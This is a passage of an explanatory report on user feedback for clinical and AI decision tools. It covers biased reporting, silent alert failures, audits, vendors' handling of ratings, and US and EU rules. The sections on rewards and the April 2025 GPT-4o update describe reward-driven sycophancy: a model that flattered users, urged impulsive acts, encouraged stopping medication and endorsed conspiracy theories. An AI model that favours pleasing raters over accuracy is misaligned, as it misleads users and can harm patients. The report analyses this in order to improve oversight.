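Neither version of the test can detect this problem, because both measure only a group's share of the reports. By Bayes' rule, the factor β by which that share exceeds its expected value equals the group's relative risk of harm multiplied by its relative rate of reporting. If the group produces at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the whole population, its relative risk is at least β/*b*. Dai, Gradu and colleagues give an example in which β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If *b* could be as high as 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the group may be no worse off than average.

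The reports alone do not show *b*, and there is reason to think it varies. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* cites earlier research in which healthcare staff were significantly more likely to report harm and near misses involving White patients than Black patients. A fault that mainly affected Black patients could then look rarer than it was. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) found a similar bias among ordinary internet users, whose reports favoured their own group in five preregistered experiments. Flagging abuse is a different task from checking a risk score, but a caseworker may also find it easier to notice an injustice to a family like their own.

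### Missed cases leave nothing to click

Users can flag a false alarm because it is on the screen. When the software misses a case, they see an ordinary screen with no alert and no feedback button. Some will learn about the case later, for example when a patient turns out to have sepsis, but by then they may not think of the software.

Four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston illustrate the difference. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced each one through logs, source code and, in one case, old backup tapes. Two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. In one of them, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy after a software upgrade.

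The other two faults stopped alerts from appearing. One alert recommended a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the alert's rule still used 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the alerts became rarer only gradually. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013 while demonstrating the alert to colleagues. By then, about 9,800 alerts had failed to appear.

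The hospital's alert for the lead tests that Massachusetts requires for two-year-olds also stopped firing for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. Wright, Hickman and colleagues estimate that about 177,000 alerts were missing, although one child could account for many of them. They found the gap by plotting how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired.

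Errors in an alert's drug list can prompt complaints or go unnoticed, depending on whether the list omits a drug or wrongly includes one. When carvedilol was missing from a list of beta blockers, doctors got unnecessary alerts and complained. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes hospitals whose lists wrongly included timolol eye drops, a beta blocker for glaucoma. Heart patients who used the drops appeared to be taking the treatment they needed, so doctors saw no alert to dismiss. In another case, a list of drugs for quitting smoking included a nasal spray for dry eyes. One of the researchers discovered that error after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

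This imbalance makes it risky to adjust a system according to complaints. Suppose 50 patients on a hospital's wards develop sepsis in a month, and the model catches 31 of them while producing 186 false alarms. The hospital raises the threshold, and the model now catches 20 and produces 60 false alarms. Complaints fall by about two-thirds, so a hospital that judged the change by flags alone would count it as a success, even though missed cases rise from 19 to 30. These numbers are invented, except that the starting sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) and ratio of false alarms match Epic's model.

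A link in the patient's chart labeled "There should have been an alert" would help, because staff could use it whenever they discovered a missed case. Somebody would still have to connect the missed case to the missing alert.

### Plausible errors and inflated counts

Any doctor will notice an absurd error, such as a mammogram recommended for a baby boy, but a plausible one, such as a wrong dose in a note, may get past several readers. If users flag absurd errors 2 per cent of the time and plausible ones 0.03 per cent of the time, a plausible error must appear about 67 times as often to collect the same number of flags. A team that ranks faults by number of flags will therefore tend to repair the absurd ones first, even if the plausible ones do more harm.

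Public incident databases have a similar bias. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five steps that must happen before an event appears in a database: somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. If half of the remaining events were lost at each step, about 3 per cent would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate person is much more likely to reach it than slow harm spread across many people, such as the harm caused by a credit model that penalises certain postcodes.

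Many flags can also come from very few people. Dai, Huang and colleagues studied 467 feedback comments on note-drafting software, 151 of them written by one doctor. Counting the different users who report a fault gives a better idea of how widespread it is, but this count can still mislead if ten nurses send the same complaint after a staff meeting. The group test has the same weakness because its basic form treats reports as independent.

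Publicity can raise the number of flags even when the system hasn't changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that public attention increases reporting and that several people may report the same event. A hospital can expect more flags in the week after a news story about faulty sepsis alerts. If a scheme is open to the public, organised campaigns can also inflate the number, as when groups flood a product with bad reviews.

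Mistaken reports are harder to remove by careful counting, but Dai, Gradu and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for them. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, the proportion of its members who were harmed is at least (β − *f*)/(*h* − *f*). Here *h* is the rate at which harmed members report and *f* is the rate at which unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. With β at 1.5, *h* at 2 and *f* at 1, at least half the group was harmed. If *f* is really 1.4, the minimum falls to 17 per cent. An agency that has only guessed at *f* should not publish either figure, but it would have good reason to check some of the group's reports.

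### Looking where nobody has complained

A random audit is the most direct way to find errors that users don't flag. Hospitals already audit patient records for harm. At a 650-bed hospital in Sweden, reviewers examined 20 randomly chosen records every month for four years (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014, *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*). A hospital could audit its AI the same way, as long as the sample included patients for whom no alert appeared.

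Audits and reports find largely different problems. In the patient sample for *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a record review found 441 patients with adverse events. Staff reports, complaints and legal claims concerned 348 patients, and only 16 patients were in both groups. Staff had reported 2 per cent of the adverse events that the review found. A hospital that replaced its reporting system with audits would therefore lose a lot of information.

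The main resource an audit needs is reviewers' time. In *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, reviewing a patient's file took a median of 19 minutes with one tool and 29 with another. The quicker tool found one adverse event in 100 patients and the slower one found 30 in a different 100, so the quicker tool may miss too many events to justify the ten minutes it saves. Reviewing 20 files a month at 29 minutes each takes nearly ten hours.

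An audit of that size can find common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases and reviewers always recognise it, reviewing 20 files a month gives an 18 per cent chance of finding it in a month and a 91 per cent chance over a year. A 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one case in 1,000 requires reviewing about 3,000 files, or 1,450 hours of work. Flags are better for rare errors that users can easily see, because every user is in effect checking outputs all day.

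Audits can also correct for unequal reporting. If Daniel's agency checks random samples of scores from both groups of families, it can estimate how many errors the tool makes about each group. It can then compare these estimates with the flags to estimate *b*, which it would otherwise have to guess.

Outcome checks compare outputs with what eventually happened, again including cases without an alert, as Tuttle and colleagues did for the Epic model. They take little work when the outcome is already in the database, but the outcome may not be known for a long time, and the system may influence it. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this by testing the model while staff could not see its alerts. A hospital may be unwilling to hide the alerts once staff rely on them. A welfare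 agency has a worse problem, because it may never learn what happened in the families it decided not to investigate.

To find alerts that have stopped working, monitoring how often each one fires takes much less work than reading patients' charts. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of firing records for 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. One reviewer looked at a graph for each alert and identified 21 with suspicious changes. Four were due to faults that neither users nor analysts had noticed, and three of these faults had completely or almost completely silenced an alert. For example, a flu vaccination reminder was missing for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.

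Eight of the other changes had innocent explanations, but the team could not explain the remaining nine. Some of the changes were years old, and the record software had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. Keeping those versions would make such investigations easier.

The team also tried control charts, which signal automatically when a count moves too far from its usual range. The team could use them for only 154 of the alerts, because the others had no stable history. The charts picked out 62 of the 154, including 18 of the 19 in that group that the reviewer had found suspicious. But only three of the 62 were among the confirmed faults, so a hospital using control charts would probably spend most of its investigation time on harmless changes.

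*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that similar faults tend to recur across organisations, so hospitals can also learn from each other's mistakes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues recommend searching drug lists for any medicine that appears both in a form that affects the whole body and in a local form, such as eye drops. A single database query could find the timolol error before a heart patient went without treatment.

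## What happens to flags sent to the company that makes the model?

A hospital can add a missing drug to an alert's list, but it can't retrain a language model. When a doctor clicks thumbs-down in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, the rating goes to the company that runs the product. That company can change the product for everyone, but it knows nothing about the patient beyond the information sent with the rating.

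In the invented example, a doctor's AI-drafted note gave a dose of 50 mg when the patient had said 15. Suppose the doctor produced the draft by pasting a transcript of the visit into one of these assistants, then clicked thumbs-down.

### What the companies collect and keep

A thumbs-down often sends the company more than the rated answer. If ChatGPT users who have opted out of training rate an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google also collects the conversation, along with uploaded files and personal content that Gemini took from connected apps, according to its *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. If the user has switched off saved activity, feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

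OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic has the same default, but its *Is my data used for model training?* describes an exception for feedback. If an employee clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may train on that conversation. A hospital that bought a business account for its no-training default should know this before its staff start rating answers. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off the rating buttons.

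Google does not train the generative models behind Workspace on feedback from its business, education and public-sector customers. Microsoft also says it does not train the language models behind its workplace Copilot on customers' feedback, though it may use the feedback to improve Copilot in other ways.

| Product and account | What a thumbs-down can send | Stated storage period | May the company train the model on it? |
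|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | The whole conversation | None on its training-data page | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| ChatGPT, business | Depends on what the organisation agrees to share | None on its training-data page | Only if the organisation opts in |
| Claude, business | The whole conversation and its settings | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Gemini, personal | The conversation, uploads and content from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Yes |
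| Gemini in Workspace apps | The rating, a category and a comment, plus the prompt, sources and answer unless the user unticks them | Up to 18 months | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, work | The rating, then the prompt and answer if the user clicks "Submit", plus files and logs if the user agrees | None on its feedback pages | Not the underlying language models |

Anthropic keeps feedback from personal accounts for five years too, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. An older version of the policy set the period at ten years.

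Copilot has stricter rules for US government customers. Microsoft collects no prompts, answers, screenshots or logs with feedback from its government environments. Users there can only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose an issue from a list, unless an administrator changes the default to allow written comments. If the Department of Veterans Affairs runs Copilot in one of these environments, Microsoft would receive a clinician's thumbs-down on a dangerous summary without the summary itself and, by default, without a written explanation.

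### Who reads the feedback, and who replies

At Google, specially trained teams review feedback from personal accounts. Microsoft says it reviews all the feedback customers submit and sends comments directly to its engineers. The customer's administrators can also read Copilot feedback, and those with either of two senior roles can see who sent it. In a hospital, the IT department may therefore be able to read feedback that a doctor thought was going privately to Microsoft.

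Anthropic removes user and customer IDs from feedback before using it. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, only a small number of staff involved in training can access personal chats that people share for training, and the company does not use the data to contact anyone. OpenAI's page on training data does not specify who reads a rated conversation.

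On their pages, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain what they may do with a rating but do not mention replying to the person who sent it. Privacy measures also make replying harder. Once Anthropic has separated a complaint from the doctor's ID, or Google has disconnected it from the doctor's account, whoever finds the cause of the problem may be unable to contact the doctor.

Microsoft comes closest to telling users what happened to their reports. Its feedback portal gives each item a status label, such as "We're looking into this", "Great News! We've fixed this" or "Not right now". The default label, "We've got it", means only that the report arrived, and the company does not promise to answer every report. A customer's administrator can block the portal or stop Microsoft from contacting users, and the portal is not available in US government environments.

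### Four uses for one thumbs-down

A company can use a flag to help with the case at hand, look for safety problems and abuse, build a test, or train a model. Only the first use could correct the doctor's note, and a thumbs-down is a poor way to request that help.

Support usually needs someone to deliberately send it the right records. Microsoft lets a customer's administrator select Copilot chat logs to send, from up to five users and 30 conversations over no more than 30 days. The administrator can read the logs first and leave out individual exchanges. But the administrator has to know that the doctor had a problem, so the doctor has to tell someone at the hospital as well as clicking thumbs-down.

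Safety teams look for harmful content and policy violations rather than ordinary mistakes. Google uses some Workspace feedback to improve features that prevent harmful or offensive content. Anthropic uses automated systems to flag personal chats for breaking its usage policy. It keeps the flagged chats for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. A wrong dose in an ordinary medical note breaks no usage policy, so a system that checks for violations isn't designed to catch it.

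A test case would be more useful. The company could store an invented transcript in which a patient says "fifteen", with a check that 15 also appears in the drafted note, and run it on each new version of the model. One well-described flag is enough to create such a test, even if few or no other users report the error. But somebody has to supply the right answer, which a thumbs-down doesn't contain, and remove the real patient's details. The company must also keep the test out of the training data, or a later model might pass because it has memorized the answer. When business customers agree to share data, OpenAI uses it to measure the quality of its models and to inform both evaluation and training.

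Training requires many ratings. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) gives an aggregated set of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an example of what the models behind its consumer Copilot could learn from. When ratings are aggregated this way, the doctor's complaint about a dose more than three times too high counts as one thumbs-down, the same as another user's complaint about a clumsy sentence.

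Microsoft (2026) introduced a Copilot measure this spring that also combines users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, from the past 28 days, into a satisfaction rate on the customer's dashboard. A hospital could have a satisfaction rate of 95 per cent and still have a serious dosing problem among the other 5 per cent of rated responses, or among errors that nobody noticed.

### How ratings become a reward

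Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. A typical way to include users' ratings has five steps:

1. Collect prompts and answers that users have rated, counting a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0.
2. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict how likely users are to approve of a given answer to a given prompt.
3. Have the language model write several answers to each of many prompts.
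4. Score each answer with the reward model and with other reward signals, such as checks of accuracy and safety, and combine the scores.
5. Adjust the language model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the higher-scoring answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the last three steps but does not explain how the company converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores.

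The weights in step 4 matter a great deal. Suppose *Q* is a score for an answer's quality, *U* is the predicted approval of users, and *w* is the weight on approval. The combined reward is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wU*

In an invented example, a doctor asks the model to check a treatment plan that contains a mistake. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, because some doctors dislike being corrected. A flattering answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval. With no weight on approval, the frank answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The two tie when *w*, the weight on approval, is 0.4, so raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 changes which answer the model learns to prefer.

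Many training methods also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Ideally, such training multiplies each answer's old probability by *e* to the power of *R*/τ, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger τ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. If the frank and flattering answers began equally likely and τ is 0.1, training on quality alone would give the flattering answer a probability of 12 per cent. Equal weights would give it a probability of 62 per cent.

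This kind of training changes how often the model gives certain answers, so even a successful round may only make an error rarer. It also doesn't correct answers the model has already given. The 50 mg stays in the patient's note until the doctor changes it, and a new model may not arrive for weeks or months. The reward model could also wrongly learn from the thumbs-down that, for example, doctors dislike long notes, because the rating doesn't identify the dose as the problem.

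Some feedback does include a better answer. In its general reviews of personal Gemini chats, Google has people judge whether answers were inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models' responses. A reviewer could correct our doctor's draft if the transcript had "fifteen". But if the speech-recognition software had already written "fifty", the draft would match the transcript, and the reviewer might reasonably conclude that the doctor had clicked the wrong rating button.

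### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, became noticeably worse after an update that gave users' ratings a larger role in training. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

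The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

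Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style. None of them named sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

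The numbers were favourable, but the testers were uneasy about the update. The company released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' doubts were flags that nobody was obliged to act on, and the company gave more weight to the average result of the trial with users. That trial was unlikely to support the doubts, because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had used the same kind of ratings as a reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

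OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users.

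Some of the examples users posted publicly were more alarming than flattery. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but its account does not specify which feedback mattered most. The people who posted had noticed the fault by reading what the model wrote, even though the average ratings from the trial had been favorable.

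How much the thumbs ratings contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published a few days later, attributed it to several changes. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, which would have been the clearest way to find out.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the trial numbers look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce such changes in future and explain their known limitations. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.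 In its first explanation, it instead proposed giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target for a general chatbot, since people may tire of flattery. It would help less with a medical draft, because a doctor who never notices that a note has the wrong dose could be satisfied with the software for years.

### How reliable are users' ratings as training data?

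Researchers worried about models learning to please their raters well before April 2025. They were already using human votes to train language models in 2019, and these votes measure what people like, which may differ from what is true. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy partly as a model exploiting quirks in the people evaluating it to make its answers look better without improving them.

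Ratings can be wrong at random or wrong in a consistent direction, and more data helps only with random errors. Suppose 60 per cent of users would approve of a frank answer and 65 per cent of a flattering one. With 100 ratings of each, the difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a developer couldn't tell which answer users preferred. With 10,000 ratings of each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. The developer could then be very confident that users preferred the flattering answer, but the extra ratings wouldn't help show which answer was right.

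Errors that users miss also bias ratings consistently, by making them too positive. At Stanford, about six in ten of the ratings researchers analysed were positive, although unsupported claims were common in the summaries. A user with no time to check a fluent summary can easily give it a thumbs-up even though it contains a wrong laboratory value. Training on that rating would reward the error as well as the fluency.

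Users may also flag answers that are right, as some of the trainee call-takers in Nashville did. Staff there could check each report against a recording, but a developer who receives only a thumbs-down has nothing comparable to check it against, and training on a mistaken one would teach the model to avoid a correct answer.

A rating also depends on who gives it. Stanford's cardiology physicians rejected nearly every answer they rated but left only 10 ratings, while the nurse practitioners were more easily satisfied and left 40. If the developer combined the two groups' ratings, the model would learn to write the broad summaries that the physicians found inadequate. In a much larger study cited by Frik and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries on more than 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, and found that averaging the scores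 hid the preferences of minority groups.

More detailed feedback appears to help. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023), also summarised by Frik and colleagues, feedback on particular components of a system produced better results than feedback on the whole output, and combining several kinds of feedback worked best. The experimenters asked people for this detail, but busy clinicians seldom provide it, so a developer of professional tools would probably learn more from a few hundred investigated flags than from many more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

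### When three organisations each hold part of the evidence

Hospitals often buy a specialised tool from a software vendor, and the tool sends text to a model made by another company. A doctor's thumbs-down then goes to the vendor or the hospital, and the model maker may never receive it. Each organisation can see only part of what went wrong.

Suppose the doctor's 50 mg came from such a tool. The draft alone does not reveal which of these faults produced it:

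| What went wrong | Evidence needed | Who is likely to have it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speech recognition heard "fifty" | The recording and the transcript | The vendor, if it keeps recordings | The vendor or its speech-recognition supplier |
| An outdated medication list in the record said 50 mg, and the draft used it | The list and what the patient said | The hospital has the list; the vendor may have the recording | The hospital can correct the list; the vendor can change which source the tool prefers |
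| The vendor's instructions told the model to fill in a standard dose | The full prompt | The vendor | The vendor |
| The model received "15" and wrote "50" | The full prompt, the answer and the model version | The vendor, and the model maker if the vendor shares them | The model maker; the vendor can add a check on doses |

The developer of the note-taking agent Hyperscribe could trace an error because its logs covered every stage. When several companies are involved, perhaps none of them has a complete log, and confidentiality rules create further gaps. The content samples that a Copilot user agrees to send may include the prompt that the language model received. The hospital's administrator can't see samples containing Microsoft's proprietary content, so the hospital may be unable to tell whether the instructions or the data caused a bad answer.

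Anthropic can have the opposite problem because its feedback records leave out raw content from connectors, which are links to other services such as Google Drive. If a file on Drive lists a dose of 15 mg, Claude reports it as 50 mg, and a doctor clicks thumbs-down, the company receives the conversation but not the file, unless somebody had copied the text into the chat. Leaving out the file is a sensible way to protect patients, but it means a reviewer can't check Claude's answer against what the file said.

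Before passing the flag on, the hospital should correct the note and save the draft, the time and the tool's version. The vendor can then replay each stage to find where 15 became 50. If the model made the error, the vendor can write an invented transcript that reliably produces the same mistake and send it to the model maker, with the prompt and the model version. This lets the model maker test the error without receiving the patient's record.

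A hospital can also describe a pattern of errors to the vendor without sharing any patient's details. Dai and colleagues give the example of a note-drafting tool that tends to make errors when patients must take medication on a schedule. A vendor that receives this description can write 50 test conversations about scheduled medicines. If it had received only one bad draft, it might have fixed just the sentence that the doctor complained about.

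### What contracts cover

The companies' standard terms deal with some of this, mainly by limiting what the companies may do with customers' data. Google commits by contract to process Workspace customers' data on their instructions and not to train its generative models on it without permission. But it handles feedback under a separate privacy notice, so a hospital should check whether its agreement with Google on patient data still applies after a doctor clicks "Submit". Microsoft describes itself as a data processor, handling feedback on its customers' behalf, and lets their administrators manage it.

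None of these terms commits the company to find the cause of a particular error, or to report back by a certain date. Apart from any legal duty to pass on information about faults, a hospital that wants this has to negotiate it. The agreement would most usefully require the vendor to

- name a person who receives safety flags, with a deadline for a first answer and another for the findings;
- keep the prompt, the sources, the answer and the model version long enough to investigate, and show the hospital the relevant parts;
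- pass reproducible faults to the model maker, with patients' details removed, and tell the hospital what the model maker replied;
- give notice before changing the model or its instructions.

A large hospital group may get all of this from a small vendor. The vendor has much less power over a model maker with millions of customers, so it may be able to promise only to forward the report and ask. It can still protect its users without the model maker's help, for example by having the software compare every dose in a draft with the transcript and highlight any that differ.

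The notice requirement would help even when nobody has flagged anything. OpenAI's testers only felt that the April update was slightly off, and ordinary users got no warning. A hospital that knew a new model was coming could first run its collected test cases, including the one with the patient who said "fifteen", and postpone the change if the resulting note contained 50.

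## What do laws and standards require of feedback channels?

The law rarely requires anyone to answer a flag, so a hospital that wants an answer has to bargain for it with its vendor. A US federal rule required some hospital software to collect users' comments. The European Union will require organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it and tell the developer about problems. Both measures can get information to people who can fix a system, but neither requires anyone to reply to the user who supplied it. Laws on serious incidents, complaints and explanations of decisions impose stronger duties, but those duties apply to formal reviews.

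### The US rule on hospital software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the criteria that patient-record software must meet for federal certification. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC's criteria therefore bind software makers but leave hospitals free to decide what to do with the software.

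ONC's April 2023 proposal in the Federal Register (2023) would have required certified software to accept users' feedback on all decision-support tools. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), known as HTI-1, kept this requirement for "evidence-based" tools but dropped it for predictive ones.

An evidence-based tool applies a rule that someone wrote from research or a clinical guideline. One example is the alert that warned anaesthetists when a heart patient had not received a beta blocker. ONC defines a predictive tool as one that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". The Epic Sepsis Model and a language model that recommends a treatment are both predictive. ONC leaves each developer to decide which of its tools meet the definition.

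HTI-1 therefore required a feedback function for the alerts that are easiest to repair, but not for predictive models, where a fault usually becomes apparent only after many comments. Developers could still add a feedback link to a predictive tool, and hospitals could ask for one.

ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a guide for developers, states that the software must let users send electronic feedback on the evidence-based tools that the hospital has switched on. The software must also let "a limited set of identified users" export the feedback in a format that other software can process. The export must include at least six fields, shown in this table for an invented comment on the beta-blocker alert.

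| Required field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Beta-blocker warning before heart surgery |
| Action taken | Alert overridden |
| User feedback, if any | "Already received beta blocker" |
| User | The anaesthetist's name |
| Date | 3 March |
| Location | Operating theatre 4 |

The list omits the patient, the time of day and the version of the alert's rule. An anaesthetist may treat several patients in one theatre in a day, so a reviewer with only these six fields might struggle to find the right chart. The teams that Rubins and colleagues describe avoided this problem because each comment sent through the feedback link came with the visit number. Software may record more than the minimum, but a hospital shouldn't assume it does.

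A developer meets the requirement by providing the export function, even if nobody at the hospital ever opens the file. The hospital doesn't have to appoint a reviewer, investigate the comments, pass them to the developer or reply.

The rule may still have increased the amount of feedback. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to meet the new criterion. That autumn, the supplier of one health system's record software added its free-text feedback link to every alert. The timing suggests the deadline prompted this change, although the supplier could have had other reasons.

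### What HTI-5 changes

From January 2025, HTI-1 did require certified software to give some hospital staff access to 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with the software. These included the name and contact details of the tool's developer, which a hospital could use to pass on a flag. They also included the tool's known risks, how the developer monitored its accuracy over time, and how often the developer corrected it after finding a problem, though the software could state that the correction schedule was unavailable.

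The company supplying the software also had to analyse each predictive tool's risks in eight areas, including safety, fairness and reliability, and take steps to reduce them. Users' flags would be useful for this analysis, but HTI-1 didn't require the company to collect any.

Both duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the HTI-5 final rule, removes or revises many certification criteria to reduce the burden on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, it removes 14 of the 60 criteria, revises seven others, and ends the disclosure and risk-management requirements for predictive tools. A hospital that wants a developer's contact details, test results or monitoring plan will then have to ask for them in the purchase agreement, and again each time the model changes.

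It is less clear what happened to the feedback function for evidence-based tools. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* marked the decision-support criterion for revision, not removal. The December 2025 proposal would have kept the feedback requirement but moved it from paragraph (C) to (B) of section 170.315(b)(11)(ii), because ONC planned to delete the paragraph before it.

ONC evidently did not intend to abolish the feedback function, but the final rule may differ from the proposal. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled back its plans significantly before finalising them, so other provisions did change. The summary at the head of the final rule does not mention feedback. The function probably survives, but this is not confirmed, and a hospital should check the amended wording of section 170.315(b)(11)(ii) before assuming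 that its supplier must keep the feedback link.

Even if the function is kept, it won't cover predictive tools. A hospital that wants nurses to be able to flag a sepsis score will have to build the link itself or get the supplier to agree to one.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires deployers to pass some concerns to developers, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive purposes, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits or which emergency patients need treatment first. They also include AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

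Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and to inform the developer "where relevant". If the deployer has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay, and stop using the system. The deployer must report serious incidents separately.

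The deployer must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. This would preserve the original score behind a flag such as Daniel's. Six months may be too short for errors that come to light slowly, such as a pattern that appears only after dozens of complaints.

Suppose Ruth had flagged her sepsis alert at a European hospital, and the alert counted as high-risk. Article 26 would not require the alert to include a feedback link, because the hospital could monitor the system in other ways, such as comparing alerts with diagnoses each month. That comparison would miss Ruth's problem, because it would check whether the alert was accurate, not whether the treatment attached to it was right.

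Ruth's flag might not have to reach the developer either. If the hospital had written the fluid protocol itself, it could correct the protocol without involving the developer. If the developer's instructions recommended fluids for every patient with an alert, the hospital would probably have to report the risk and suspend the system. Suspension would leave other patients without sepsis alerts, so managers might hesitate to conclude that one nurse's comment was sufficient reason.

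Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information about how a system performs after its release. The monitoring must be active and systematic, continue throughout the system's lifetime, and be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Developers must write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

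The information may come from deployers or other sources. Users' flags are an obvious source, especially for errors that leave no trace in the data, but Article 72 does not specifically require them. A developer could perhaps comply by analysing logs and accuracy statistics without reading users' comments. Police and other law-enforcement deployers don't have to share sensitive operational data, so developers may learn less about problems there.

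Neither article gives the user a right to a reply. The deployer informs the developer, and the developer checks whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, but Ruth might never learn of either step.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set deadlines of August 2026 for the listed sensitive purposes and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but amendments adopted in 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A benefits agency has about a year left to prepare, and a hospital using an AI medical device has about 20 months. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

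### Voluntary standards and instructions to agencies

Some standards address feedback more explicitly than the laws do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how organisations should manage their AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) gives US federal agencies instructions on using AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group.

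| Standard | Who follows it | What it calls for | Must anyone answer the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 3.3 | Any organisation that chooses to | Ways for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, with the results built into how the organisation evaluates the system | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | Organisations that adopt the standard | A process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system, and a way for interested parties to report harmful effects | No fixed deadline; the accompanying guidance recommends a timely response |
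| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Consulting end users and the public, and using their feedback where appropriate | No |
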